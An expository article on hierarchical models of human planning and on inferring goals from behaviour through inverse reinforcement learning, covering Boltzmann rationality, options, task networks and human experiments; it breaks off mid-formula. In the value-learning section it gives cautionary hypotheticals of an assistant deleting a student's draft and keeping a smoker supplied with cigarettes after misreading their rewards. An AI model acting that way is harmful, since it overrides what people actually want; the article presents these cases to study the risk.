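# Hierarchical models of human planning and the inference of human goals from behaviour

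## Why failed behaviour misleads a goal-inferring machine

A hierarchical model of human planning describes a person as breaking a broad aim into tasks, and the tasks into movements. Researchers in cognitive science and machine learning build such models partly to infer what a person wanted from what the person did. Most of the difficulty in this inference comes from failure. People often don't get what they want, so a method that treats actions as evidence of goals must account for how a person can want one thing and do another.

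In a 2020 exchange on the Alignment Forum website, the AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner imagined playing a racing game that he wants to win, and losing because he drives badly. To interpret this correctly, an observer would have to infer that he can judge his own performance, that he wanted to do well, and that his lower-level planning faculties caused the poor result. But someone with no sense of his own performance might drive in much the same way and believe he was doing well, and so might someone who didn't care about winning and was looking at the scenery.

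Steiner was replying to Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a PhD student at MIT who posted as xuan. Zhi-Xuan had just announced a plan to model humans as hierarchical planners, probably based on an existing robotics method for planning tasks and motions together, and to infer their goals and subgoals (states or tasks pursued because they serve a further goal). Zhi-Xuan thought AI systems ought to represent the tasks, goals and reasons for acting that people themselves treat as means or ends. Steiner asked whether such a model could also learn human foibles, and guessed that varied enough driving data might suffice.

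Most work on inferring goals from behaviour uses models of planning without layers, and its standard assumptions about error make the racing driver's behaviour hard to understand.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task as states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each step and a discount rate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats it as the framework that economists and machine-learning researchers share when they infer preferences from choices over time. In the racing game, a state would be the position and speed of every car, and an action would be a setting of wheel, throttle and brake. The transition probabilities would cover the game's physics and the other players' behaviour. The reward function scores states or actions to represent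 what the agent wants; here it might give 1 for crossing the line first and 0 for everything else. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead worth γ^t times its immediate value.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that golf can be modelled in the same way. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a club and a type of shot, each shot has a cost of 1, and the transition probabilities represent uncertainty about where the ball will land. The model could represent a poor golfer's wild shots as wider uncertainty about the landing spot, but only if the modeller already knows how poor the golfer is.

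A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is all that behaviour can reveal: someone who watched a driver forever would learn how he drives in every situation, and would still have to work out why. The link between policy and reward runs through the value of an action, written Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted reward to expect afterwards if every later choice is the best one:

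Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Most of the value of braking before a corner therefore comes from still being on the track after the corner. A perfect planner takes the action with the highest Q in every state.

An agent of this kind is modelled as a flat planner, which chooses only among single actions. It chooses each wheel and pedal setting in a very long series, without a separate decision to overtake on the next straight. Zhi-Xuan also objected to this model on other grounds, arguing that talk of rewards tends to hide the fact that many human goals are subgoals within higher-level plans.

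### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed it as a problem about optimal behaviour, and began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. There is always more than one. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and less trivial alternatives are easy to find. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes an agent that keeps returning to one state. Its preferred action there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The agent may value the state it returns to, but it could just as well value one of the other two and accept a 0.3 chance of reaching it.

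Learning the policy directly is enough to copy an agent, but a reward carries over to situations the data never covered. Rawat and Rust give the example of Google Maps, where researchers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of IRL in the real world.

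Since the data rarely single out one reward function, Ramachandran and Amir compute a probability for each candidate. This is Bayesian IRL (BIRL), and it rests on Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the plausibility of a reward function R before anyone has watched the agent. For a task with a destination, a sensible prior might favour reward functions that give high rewards to a few states and low rewards to the rest. The other factor is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if R were the agent's reward function. Calculating it requires a model of how the agent chooses actions based on what it wants. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and that its policy stays the same over time. They can then treat the choices as independent given R and multiply their probabilities.

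Cognitive scientists call the same kind of computation inverse planning. It infers which goal would have produced the observed actions, given a model of how the agent plans. Baker and colleagues describe it as running the principle of rationality in reverse. The principle is that people tend to pursue their desires efficiently, given what they believe. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. The weight each explanation gets depends on the prior over goals and on how much erratic movement the planning model allows.

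### The Boltzmann rule

A model with no room for error would be useless for people. If a driver who wants to win always takes the best action, one missed corner proves that he didn't want to win. Most methods therefore assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β times its value):

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator covers all the available actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two actions have values 10 and 9, and β is 1. Then exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(9) about 8,103, so the better action has probability 22,026 / 30,129, or about 0.73, and the worse one about 0.27. Only the gap between the values matters, so values of 2 and 1 would give the same probabilities. With a gap of 5, the probability of the worse action drops to 0.007, so large mistakes are rare. Raising β to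 5 with the original gap of 1 has the same effect, and at β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either action.

According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this rule is still the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward function from people's comparisons of pairs of model outputs. Standard approaches use a single fixed β to represent how noisy the feedback is overall.

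Economists reached the same formula with models, surveyed by Rawat and Rust, in which people make no mistakes. Each option carries an extra payoff that the chooser can see and the observer can't. If these hidden payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel (or extreme value) distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. A good fit to the data therefore can't show whether a driver made a mistake or had a reason the observer couldn't see.

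### How repeated failure becomes a preference

Under the Boltzmann rule, errors are independent from one moment to the next, have no habitual direction, and occur with a frequency that depends only on how much value they lose. Human errors, however, are often consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest and has the highest reward, but the person takes route A four days in a row.

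If the observer already knows the reward function, the Boltzmann model predicts route B on day five with the same confidence as on day one, despite four days of evidence. In this model, past choices carry no information about future ones once the current state is known.

Now suppose the observer has to infer the reward and considers only two hypotheses, that the walker values B at 10 and A at 9, or the reverse. With β at 1, a walker who prefers B takes A on all four days with probability 0.27⁴, about 0.005. A walker who prefers A does so with probability 0.73⁴, about 0.29. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the odds are now roughly 55 to 1 that the walker prefers A. Letting the observer attribute the choices to noise doesn't help much, because a walker who chooses by coin toss takes A all four times with probability 0.06, still well below 0.29. The correct explanation,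 that the walker prefers the short route but takes the long one out of habit, isn't among the hypotheses, so no amount of data can favour it.

If a racing driver always turns into corners too late, a goal-inferring machine counts each late turn as one more independent piece of evidence that he likes turning in late. The consistency of the error misleads it much more than the error's size. The machine will treat a single large blunder as noise but soon infer a preference from a small error repeated every lap.

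Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of separate choices, so that a policy's probability grows with its expected total reward. Four days on route A then raise the probability of every policy that takes route A, and the model predicts route A on day five. They tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted real players far more accurately than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as an imitation model trained on much more data. This is decent evidence that people's deviations are correlated over time. But the experimenters supplied the reward function, so they tested only the prediction of behaviour, not the hope that a better model of the player would also yield better inferences about reward.

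Another mismatch, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, is that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of the value of every action. Such a person would know that two options are worth 10 and 9 and still sometimes pick the 9. A bad driver may instead overestimate the value of braking late, or choose the right moment to brake but mistime the pedal. The model has to represent all of these errors with a single β.

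Noisy rationality, which treats errors as random, also gives a machine no way to infer the direction of a person's error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work and had wanted to finish sooner. Noisy rationality gives no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and had wanted to finish even later.

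### Misspecification and prediction

This problem is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the human and the process that really produced the behaviour. A 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans lists several ways it can enter IRL, one of which applies to the driver. If an observer wrongly thinks a person is capable of an action, it may infer that he places a high value on not taking it. An observer that assumes the driver has the skill to hold the racing line may infer that he enjoys driving through the gravel. Forgetting can mislead in a similar way. If someone keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, an algorithm that reads key-presses might infer that resetting passwords is one of his goals.

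They also ran the inference on an invented case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and she puts it off until the last one. One version of the algorithm modelled her as optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, meaning that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because only heavy noise could explain the whole sequence. A second version allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people weigh the near future so heavily that their preferences reverse as a date approaches. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

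A wrong reward function can often predict behaviour well, which makes the error hard to detect. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers the person likes boring tasks will predict correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a system with the right goal but slightly wrong details could easily do worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) supports this concern with a formal analysis, which shows that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

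### When a machine adopts the inferred reward

Much of this is tolerable in a program that only predicts what people will do next. It matters much more in value learning, the proposal that AI systems should find out what people value, partly by watching them, and then act on it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, once an observer has a probability for each reward function, the policy with the least expected loss is the one that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of those functions. Any mistake in that average therefore becomes part of what the machine tries to achieve. If the observer thinks the driver most likely enjoys running wide, the best driving assistant by this standard runs wide more reliably than he ever did, whereas a machine that merely imitated him would repeat his mistakes only as often as he made them.

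Shah and colleagues give a similar example about the student with the late paper. An assistant that attributed the late nights to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. This assistant has assumed the wrong bias, so adding psychology to the model prevents such mistakes only if the psychology is right. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values, and an assistant using that model would keep the person supplied with cigarettes.

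The Boltzmann rule can still be a good choice in some settings. Laidlaw and Dragan criticise it but also credit it with successful collaboration between people and machines using data from a single task, for instance in helping someone reach a goal that the machine doesn't know in advance. Where people are competent and their mistakes are random, one noise parameter may be enough.

The obvious remedy is to model the particular ways in which people go wrong. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, inferring both along with the agent's preferences. After three episodes in which an agent ate twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café, their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent (±7 points) agreed, which is close to an even split. Even when the bias is known, it may not be possible to determine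 the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that for agents who discount hyperbolically, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough information to identify the right policy. The model used by Evans and colleagues also leaves out mistakes in carrying out a plan. Its agents may not know which shops are open, or may give in to the temptation of a donut, but they can't know the way, keep to the plan and still walk into a wall by accident.

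## What it means to plan hierarchically

A person can make a mistake in carrying out a plan only if the plan is separate from the movements that carry it out. Psychologists who study driving have long separated the two. In 1985 John Michon distinguished three levels of driving. At the strategic level, a driver decides where to go, which route to take and whether the trip is worth making. At the manoeuvring level, the driver overtakes, turns at junctions and judges gaps in traffic, over seconds. At the control level, the driver steers and brakes in fractions of a second, mostly automatically. Steiner's racing driver, who wants to win but steers badly, has a problem only at the control level.

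In *From control of the vehicle to personal self-control*, Hatakka, Keskinen and colleagues present a four-level model of driving in which the driver's goals and motives are essential. They intended it to guide driver education and based it on a review of earlier ideas, not new experiments.

Michon also wanted a model to explain how control moves from one level to another at the right moment, which a list of levels can't do. Computer scientists have developed several exact models of this to help machines plan. Experiments are needed to find out whether people plan in the same way, but all of these models can describe the same human errand, in which someone at home wants food for dinner and has a car.

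### Options

A Markov decision process becomes hierarchical when the agent can choose whole routines as well as single actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call these routines options. An option consists of an initiation set I, the states where it may start; a policy π, which the agent follows while the option runs; and a termination function α(s), the probability of stopping on reaching state s.

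For an option called drive-to-shop, the initiation set contains the states in which the person is in the car with the keys. The policy π gives the probability of each wheel and pedal setting in each traffic situation. The termination function α is 1 in the shop's car park and 0 on the road, though it could also be 1 after a breakdown. Once the person starts the option, they take an action drawn from π and the car moves to a new state. The option then stops with probability α, or continues with another action from π. When it stops, the person chooses another option.

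Single actions also fit this definition. Braking is an option that can start wherever braking is possible, always picks the brake, and always stops after one step. The agent is therefore always choosing among options, some of which last one step and others half an hour.

The value of an option has almost the same form as the value of an action:

Q(s, o) = E[ r + γ^k max Q(s′, o′) ]

Here r is the discounted reward that the agent collects while option o runs, k is the number of steps it lasts, and s′ is the state where it stops. The maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, and E is the average over the ways the option could turn out. Suppose that being at the shop is worth 10, γ is 0.99 per minute and the journey brings no reward. A five-minute drive then has a value of about 9.5 and a 20-minute walk about 8.2. The person can compare these two values without considering the individual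 actions involved, such as turning the steering wheel.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated how much calculation this saves in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each move succeeded with probability 2/3 and otherwise went in one of the other three directions. In each room, the agent had two options, each of which took it to one of the room's two hallways. The researchers calculated the value of each cell, working outwards from a goal in one of the hallways. Two rounds of calculation reached only the cells within two moves of the goal when the agent used single actions, but covered all four rooms when it used the hallway options. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent needed single actions as well, because the hallway options stopped only at hallways.

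Options also change what an observer can conclude from a single action. At a junction where the shop is to the left and the office to the right, the driver's turn depends on which option is running, which the observer can't see. Sutton and colleagues point out that when an agent follows options, its policy over single actions usually depends on what has happened since the current option began, not only on the present state. This breaks the assumption that let Ramachandran and Amir treat a person's choices as independent and multiply their probabilities.

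In the basic version, the agent follows an option until the option ends. Sutton and colleagues also describe an agent that compares, at every step, the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. If a driver on the way to a shop hears on the radio that it has closed, the basic agent still drives to the car park, while the second agent turns round.

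### Task networks

A hierarchical task network (HTN) describes the errand as tasks and ways of doing them, without using rewards. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version with two kinds of task. A primitive task is an action that has preconditions and makes some facts true and others false. Parking, for example, requires the car to be at the shop and a space to be free; afterwards the car is parked and the space is no longer free. A compound task, such as getting food, has to be broken down into smaller tasks.

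A method is one way of breaking a compound task into smaller tasks, with some constraints on their order. One method for getting food might contain five tasks: find the keys, find the shopping bags, drive to the shop, buy the food and drive home. The keys and bags must be found before the drive, but in either order. Driving to the shop is itself a compound task, perhaps with one method for the main road and another for the back streets. A second method for getting food might be to order a delivery.

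The planner replaces each compound task with the contents of one of its methods until only actions remain. It then looks for an order that respects every constraint and in which each action's preconditions hold when that action begins. The actions in such an order are a solution.

Unlike a set of options, a basic HTN has no values or probabilities, so a plan either is a solution or isn't. Using it to model a fallible person requires adding a rule for how people choose among methods. The methods also exclude plans that would work. If no method for getting food includes taking it from a neighbour, a sequence of actions that does so isn't a solution. Steiner similarly observes that people can decide to get groceries without specifying that they mean going to a shop and not robbing a neighbour, because their more concrete ways of thinking about the task fill in that detail.

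### Planning only the next step

Planning every detail in advance is often wasted effort, because the planner can't know, for example, which parking space will be free. The robotics method that Zhi-Xuan had in mind, from Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, avoids this waste. The robot commits to a short abstract plan, works out only the first step in detail, and carries out that step before planning the next one.

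The abstract plan is short because it leaves out some of the preconditions. At the most abstract level, buying food might require only a shop, and less abstract levels add the requirements of being there and having money. If the first step of the plan is an action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot turns the step into a subgoal, which consists of the conditions that would allow the rest of the abstract plan to succeed. It then applies the same procedure to that subgoal, with more of the preconditions restored. Once it has achieved the subgoal, it observes the state of the world and goes on to the second step.

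In the main example, a robot has to wash an object, A, and then put it in a storage room. Its first plan has just those two steps. To wash A, the robot has to pick it up and put it in the washer, but two other objects, B and C, are in the way. The robot moves C, then B, then puts A in the washer and runs it. It plans the trip to storage only after A is washed, starting from wherever A has ended up. While holding A, it finds that a fourth object, D, blocks the path, so it puts A down, moves D aside and picks A up again. Someone who saw the robot put A down might think it had abandoned the job.

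Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also tested the method on cleaning and tidying a simulated house. A typical run took 65 steps and needed 169 separate plans, none longer than seven steps. Keeping plans short greatly reduces the search because the number of possible plans generally grows exponentially with their length. If every step offered five choices, there would be about 10^45 sequences of 65 steps, while 169 searches through seven-step sequences would cover about 13 million. The hierarchy didn't really help when the task was to swap two blocks, since each block was in the other's way.

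With this approach, the robot may carry out one step in a way that blocks a later one. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez try to choose abstract steps for which this can't happen. They prove that when it does happen, a robot that can undo its actions will still reach any goal that was reachable at the start, though it will waste effort on the way. A driver who plans only as far as the shop may discover in the car park that his wallet is at home. If he drives back for it, this looks to an observer much like a change of mind.

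### Context agents

Steiner's own model, the context agent, has fewer restrictions. Each context is a small model of part of the world, with its own states, actions and transition probabilities, but its reward function comes from outside. The agent finds the best policy within its current context and selects that policy's first action. If the action is a physical movement, the agent performs it. Any other action moves the agent to another context and sets the goal there. For instance, going to the shop is an action in the context of planning an evening and becomes the goal in the context of driving.

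Contexts can also lead back to each other. Steiner gives the example of cycling to the shop when his bike light fails. He decides to buy batteries, and this decision returns him to the context of going to the shop, now with a different reward function. A strict hierarchy doesn't allow this, because its plans only move from the general to the specific. If loops are allowed, the agent could circle among contexts without ever taking a physical action, so Steiner requires it to reach one eventually with probability 1. He suggests that some randomness in the agent's choices can help break cycles.

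After every physical action, the context agent records what it observes, returns to its starting context and plans again from the top. It keeps heading for the shop only as long as going there is still the best choice. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's robot instead keeps to its abstract plan while it works through the steps. When circumstances change, an observer should therefore expect that a context agent can drop the errand at any moment, whereas a committed planner may finish a trip that no longer makes sense.

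### A taxi in a grid

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, introduces a driving task small enough to calculate by hand. A taxi starts on a random square of a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares, which are red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one of the marked squares and wants to go to one of them, possibly the same one. The taxi can move one square north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger, or put the passenger down. Every action has a reward of −1, including driving into a wall, which leaves the taxi where it is. Trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place has a reward of −10, and a successful delivery has a reward of +20 and ends the episode. There are 500 states, because the taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger in any of five places (including the taxi), and the destination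 any of four.

Dietterich divides the task into two subtasks, Get and Put. Both use a further subtask, Navigate, to reach a marked square, where Get picks up the passenger and Put drops the passenger off. The taxi has to learn Navigate only once, and while it navigates it can ignore whether the passenger is on board.

The value of choosing a subtask also splits into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

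V(a, s) is the reward expected while subtask a runs, and C(i, s, a) is the reward expected for completing the larger task i afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one square from red, where a passenger is waiting to go to blue, seven moves from red. Each action has a reward of −1. Get takes two actions, a move and the pick-up, so V is −2. Completing the task then takes eight more actions and earns 20, so C is −8 + 20 = 12. The value of starting with Get is therefore −2 + 12 = 10.

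The taxi example also distinguishes exactly between a subgoal and a final goal. Dietterich gives each subtask a pseudo-reward, a score for the states in which the subtask can end. It affects how the taxi learns to do the subtask but never counts towards the taxi's total reward. Reaching red is a subgoal in this sense. If the passenger were already in the taxi and wanted to go to blue, reaching red would be worth nothing, but the delivery would still be worth 20. Similarly, on the shopping trip, someone who is offered a lift stops looking for the car keys but still wants dinner.

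Some layers of a plan come from the task itself. A taxi driver has to fetch the passenger before making the delivery, so even a perfect flat planner would follow that order. Other layers come from the planner. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of a taxi driver whose workplace is on the square to the right of blue. She knows the way to work, so she finds it easier to reach blue by driving to work and then going one square west. She takes this detour to save herself the effort of planning a new route, not because the task requires it.

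### Routines and the skill to carry them out

Researchers often call routines skills, as Cundy and Filan do when they describe walking and taking a taxi as existing skills for crossing a city. But choosing a routine is different from carrying it out well, so it helps to call the routine an option and to use skill for how reliably the person achieves the chosen subgoal. Two racing drivers might want the same thing and choose the same option, a clean lap with ten corners, but one takes each corner properly with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.8. If success at each corner is independent, the first driver completes a clean lap about 60 per cent of the time and the second about 11 per cent.

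Skill can still influence which option a person chooses. The value of an option depends on the chance that it goes wrong, so a bad driver who knows he is bad may take the bus to the shop, while one who overestimates his skill takes the car. So it matters whether Steiner's driver can judge his own performance.

Cundy and Filan allow for different amounts of error at different levels. Their agent chooses among options by the Boltzmann rule with one value of β, and can carry out an option with a higher β, because people have some well-practised skills they can rely on. Steiner's driver would need the reverse, with a high β for choosing what to attempt and a lower one for driving. But a low β makes errors vary randomly, so it wouldn't describe a driver who turns into every corner late. An option describes him more naturally, because its policy can be any rule, including one that always turns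 in late, and he may have chosen that option because he wants to win.

### The best plan within a hierarchy

Sometimes a person chooses well, executes the plan perfectly and still does worse than necessary, because the available routines can't be combined into the best plan. Dietterich's division of the taxi task avoids this problem because Navigate can use any route, but Cundy and Filan's driver faces it. If she goes from red to blue by way of her workplace, she makes nine moves instead of seven and ends up with 8 instead of 10. If she had no other way of reaching blue, this would be the best plan available to her, though not the best overall.

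Sutton and colleagues show that the best value an agent can achieve with a restricted set of options may be lower than the best value possible in the task. Adding every single-step action to the set removes this limit. A real driver can always turn the wheel, so in principle she could find the shorter route to blue. She may miss it, according to Cundy and Filan, because people have a limited ability to plan and may not even consider the best alternative. For example, someone who needs to cross a city may choose a taxi over walking without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle. It would be wrong to infer from this choice that the person likes sitting in taxis.

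Dietterich also shows that an agent can miss the best plan that its own hierarchy allows. Suppose a robot in the left-hand of two rooms has to reach a goal in the right-hand one in as few moves as possible. It has one subtask for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal. Two doors connect the rooms. The robot needs two moves to get through the lower door and six more to reach the goal, or four moves to get through the upper door and two more to reach the goal. If the first subtask treats both exits as equally good, the robot leaves by the lower door because it is nearer, and takes eight moves in total instead of six.

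Dietterich calls a policy recursively optimal if each subtask is done as well as possible given the subtasks below it, and hierarchically optimal if it collects the most reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. The robot's policy is only recursively optimal. He accepts this weaker standard because it lets the robot learn a subtask without reference to where it will be used, and so reuse it elsewhere. In the two-room example, the robot chooses its exit correctly if the upper exit is scored at −2 and the lower one at −6, the total reward for the rest of the journey from each. But someone has to know those numbers, and working them out can take as much effort as solving the whole problem without a hierarchy.

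A shopper who always leaves the car park by the nearest exit, even when the far one faces home, is making the same mistake as the robot. He treats leaving the car park as a separate task from getting home, so he takes a longer route even if he drives perfectly and doesn't prefer that route.

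## Evidence that people plan in layers

A hierarchical planner and a flat one might make exactly the same movements when fetching the car keys, driving to the shop and coming home with dinner. To tell them apart, experimenters need situations in which the two would differ, such as a choice between two equally long routes, or a setback that affects progress towards a subgoal but not the final result.

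### Error signals for subgoals

Reinforcement learning agents learn from prediction errors, the gaps between how well things are going and how well the agent expected them to go. Neuroscientists have found brain activity that resembles these errors. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009) considered what the brain would need to learn with options. They suggested that the prefrontal cortex might keep track of the option in progress, and pointed out that a hierarchical learner needs extra prediction errors for its subgoals, much as Dietterich's taxi needs a pseudo-reward to learn each subtask. Such a learner should produce one of these errors when a subgoal moves further away, even if its prospects of reaching the final goal haven't changed.

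Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested for hierarchical learning in 2011 with a game in which participants drove a truck to a package and then took the package to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new position along the way. In the crucial trials, the jump made the drive to the package longer and the drive from there to the house shorter by the same amount. This makes no difference to a flat learner whose only reward is the delivery, but it sets back a hierarchical learner that also has the subgoal of reaching the package. Both electrical recordings and brain imaging showed a response to these jumps, which counts against the idea that people are purely flat learners. But the rules of the game made everyone fetch the package first, so the experiment can't show that people create subgoals on their own.

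Diuk and colleagues later used a gambling task with two levels of choice and found separate error signals for the two levels. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Rasmussen, Voelker and Eliasmith, 2017) describes a detailed simulation of neurons that learns hierarchically and behaves consistently with the brain data. So a brain could work this way, though other designs might fit the same data. Botvinick and Weinstein argue in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014) that hierarchy may matter for planning as well as learning, because people can imagine the outcome of a whole routine in advance.

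Flat and hierarchical accounts of planning explain habits differently. In a flat account, a habit is a tendency to repeat single actions that were rewarded before, and a separate mechanism determines whether habit or deliberation controls behaviour. In a hierarchical account, a habit is a sequence of actions that a deliberate planner selects as a unit. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) compared the two accounts using a task with two consecutive choices. If habits are sequences, someone who makes the first choice out of habit should make the second out of habit too. The evidence favoured the hierarchical account.

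### Where people divide a task

The instructions for the delivery game gave people the subgoal. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) asked which subgoals people find for themselves. They first worked out which ones people should find, since a hierarchy helps only if it divides the task in the right places. In a grid of rooms like the one Sutton and colleagues used, routines for reaching the doorways again helped, but an agent with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than a flat agent.

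To score a hierarchy, Solway and colleagues calculate the probability that an agent choosing all its policies at random would get every task right. Each extra option lowers this probability, because it gives the agent another way to choose wrongly wherever that option is available. But the agent has to guess an option's policy correctly only once, and can then reuse the option in many tasks. The best hierarchies usually divide a task at its bottlenecks, the narrow passages between densely connected regions.

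In their first experiment, 40 participants learned which three locations were next to each of the ten locations in a town, but never saw a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere while making deliveries. After adjusting for chance, participants made the two bottleneck locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. All the locations had three neighbours and came up equally often on average, so participants couldn't have identified the bottleneck by considering each location separately.

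The next two experiments left out the question about bus stops, because it may prompt people to look for somewhere central. Ten participants had to name any one location on the shortest route between two places, and tended to name the bottleneck. Another 21 judged whether a given location was on the shortest route, and gave correct answers faster when it was the bottleneck. Both results suggest that people think of the bottleneck between regions first and fill in the other steps later.

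The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Its positions form three regions, one for each peg that the largest disc can be on. Some problems have two solutions with the same number of moves, but one crosses a single boundary between regions and the other crosses two. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and seven mostly chose the one with two. A flat planner that only counts moves would not favour either solution.

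Brain imaging offers some evidence that people use these divisions when they plan. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016) scanned people as they planned journeys on a virtual underground railway. A traveller can represent a journey as a long list of stations or as a short list of lines and changes. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the premotor cortex increased with how demanding it was to represent the plan in terms of lines, and the same regions carried distinct signals for lines and for changes of line. The participants' choices also fitted a hierarchical plan. Such scans show that this activity accompanies hierarchical planning, but can't prove that it produces the plan.

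Solway and colleagues suggest that people may discover bottlenecks simply by learning to predict what comes next, and don't think that people calculate the score of every hierarchy. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (2024) develops a similar idea. In the study, 120 participants (after exclusions) guided visitors round a virtual museum of 15 rooms grouped into wings. The paper attributes their use of the wings to a successor representation, a learned estimate of how often each place will come up in the near future, starting from the current one.

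### Hierarchies that lengthen the journey

A hierarchy learned for one set of trips can be wrong for another. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, model people as grouping places into clusters, planning a route from cluster to cluster, and working out the steps only within the current cluster. With N places and an efficient hierarchy of L levels, the time and memory needed to start a plan grow roughly as

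N^(1/L) + L

For a billion places and nine levels, this comes to 10 + 9 = 19 units, compared with a billion for a flat planner. To save this much, the planner must ignore all but one of the connections between any two clusters, so it may miss a shortcut.

In the first experiment, 87 people learned a ring of ten stations, numbered here from 1 to 10. They repeatedly practised the trips from 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, mixed with random trips. The model puts places that occur in the same trip into the same cluster, so it divides the ring into stations 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. Participants then had to travel from 6 to 1, which takes five moves in either direction. Of the 87 participants, 58 chose the direction that crosses one cluster boundary over the direction that crosses two. The ring is symmetrical, so a theory based only on the shape of the network can't explain this preference.

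In the second experiment, Tomov and colleagues removed station 10, which left four moves in one direction and five in the other. After similar practice, 53 of 78 people set off in the longer direction. This preference was significantly stronger than in a group of 87 who had practised only random trips. Results were similar when people could see the whole map, so mistaken beliefs about the network could not explain the preference. In another experiment, with 127 participants, the researchers changed the practice trips halfway through, and the preferred direction changed too.

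Participants received a fixed fee, so they had a reason to finish quickly, and going the right way only took pressing an arrow key. Most of those with the misleading practice still set off the wrong way. An observer using a flat Boltzmann model would count this as evidence that they preferred the longer route, as with the walker who keeps taking route A.

Tomov and colleagues also found that people group neighbouring places with similar rewards, and that these groups affect the routes they plan. People would have no reason to group places by reward if the groups served only planning. Grouping by reward complicates goal inference, because an observer can't first work out a person's hierarchy and then treat it as independent of what the person finds rewarding.

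### The cost of working out a plan

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) directly includes the effort of planning in what a person tries to minimise, which the two previous accounts do not. Its account is resource-rational, meaning that it is based on the best use of limited mental resources. In the paper's example, someone has to get from work to the post office, a trip they rarely make. Going by way of a familiar café may take longer but be much easier to plan.

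The account has three layers. At the bottom, a search algorithm looks for a path π from the present state s to a subgoal z, and takes time t to find it. The value of heading for z is

R(s, z) = E[ −|π| − t ]

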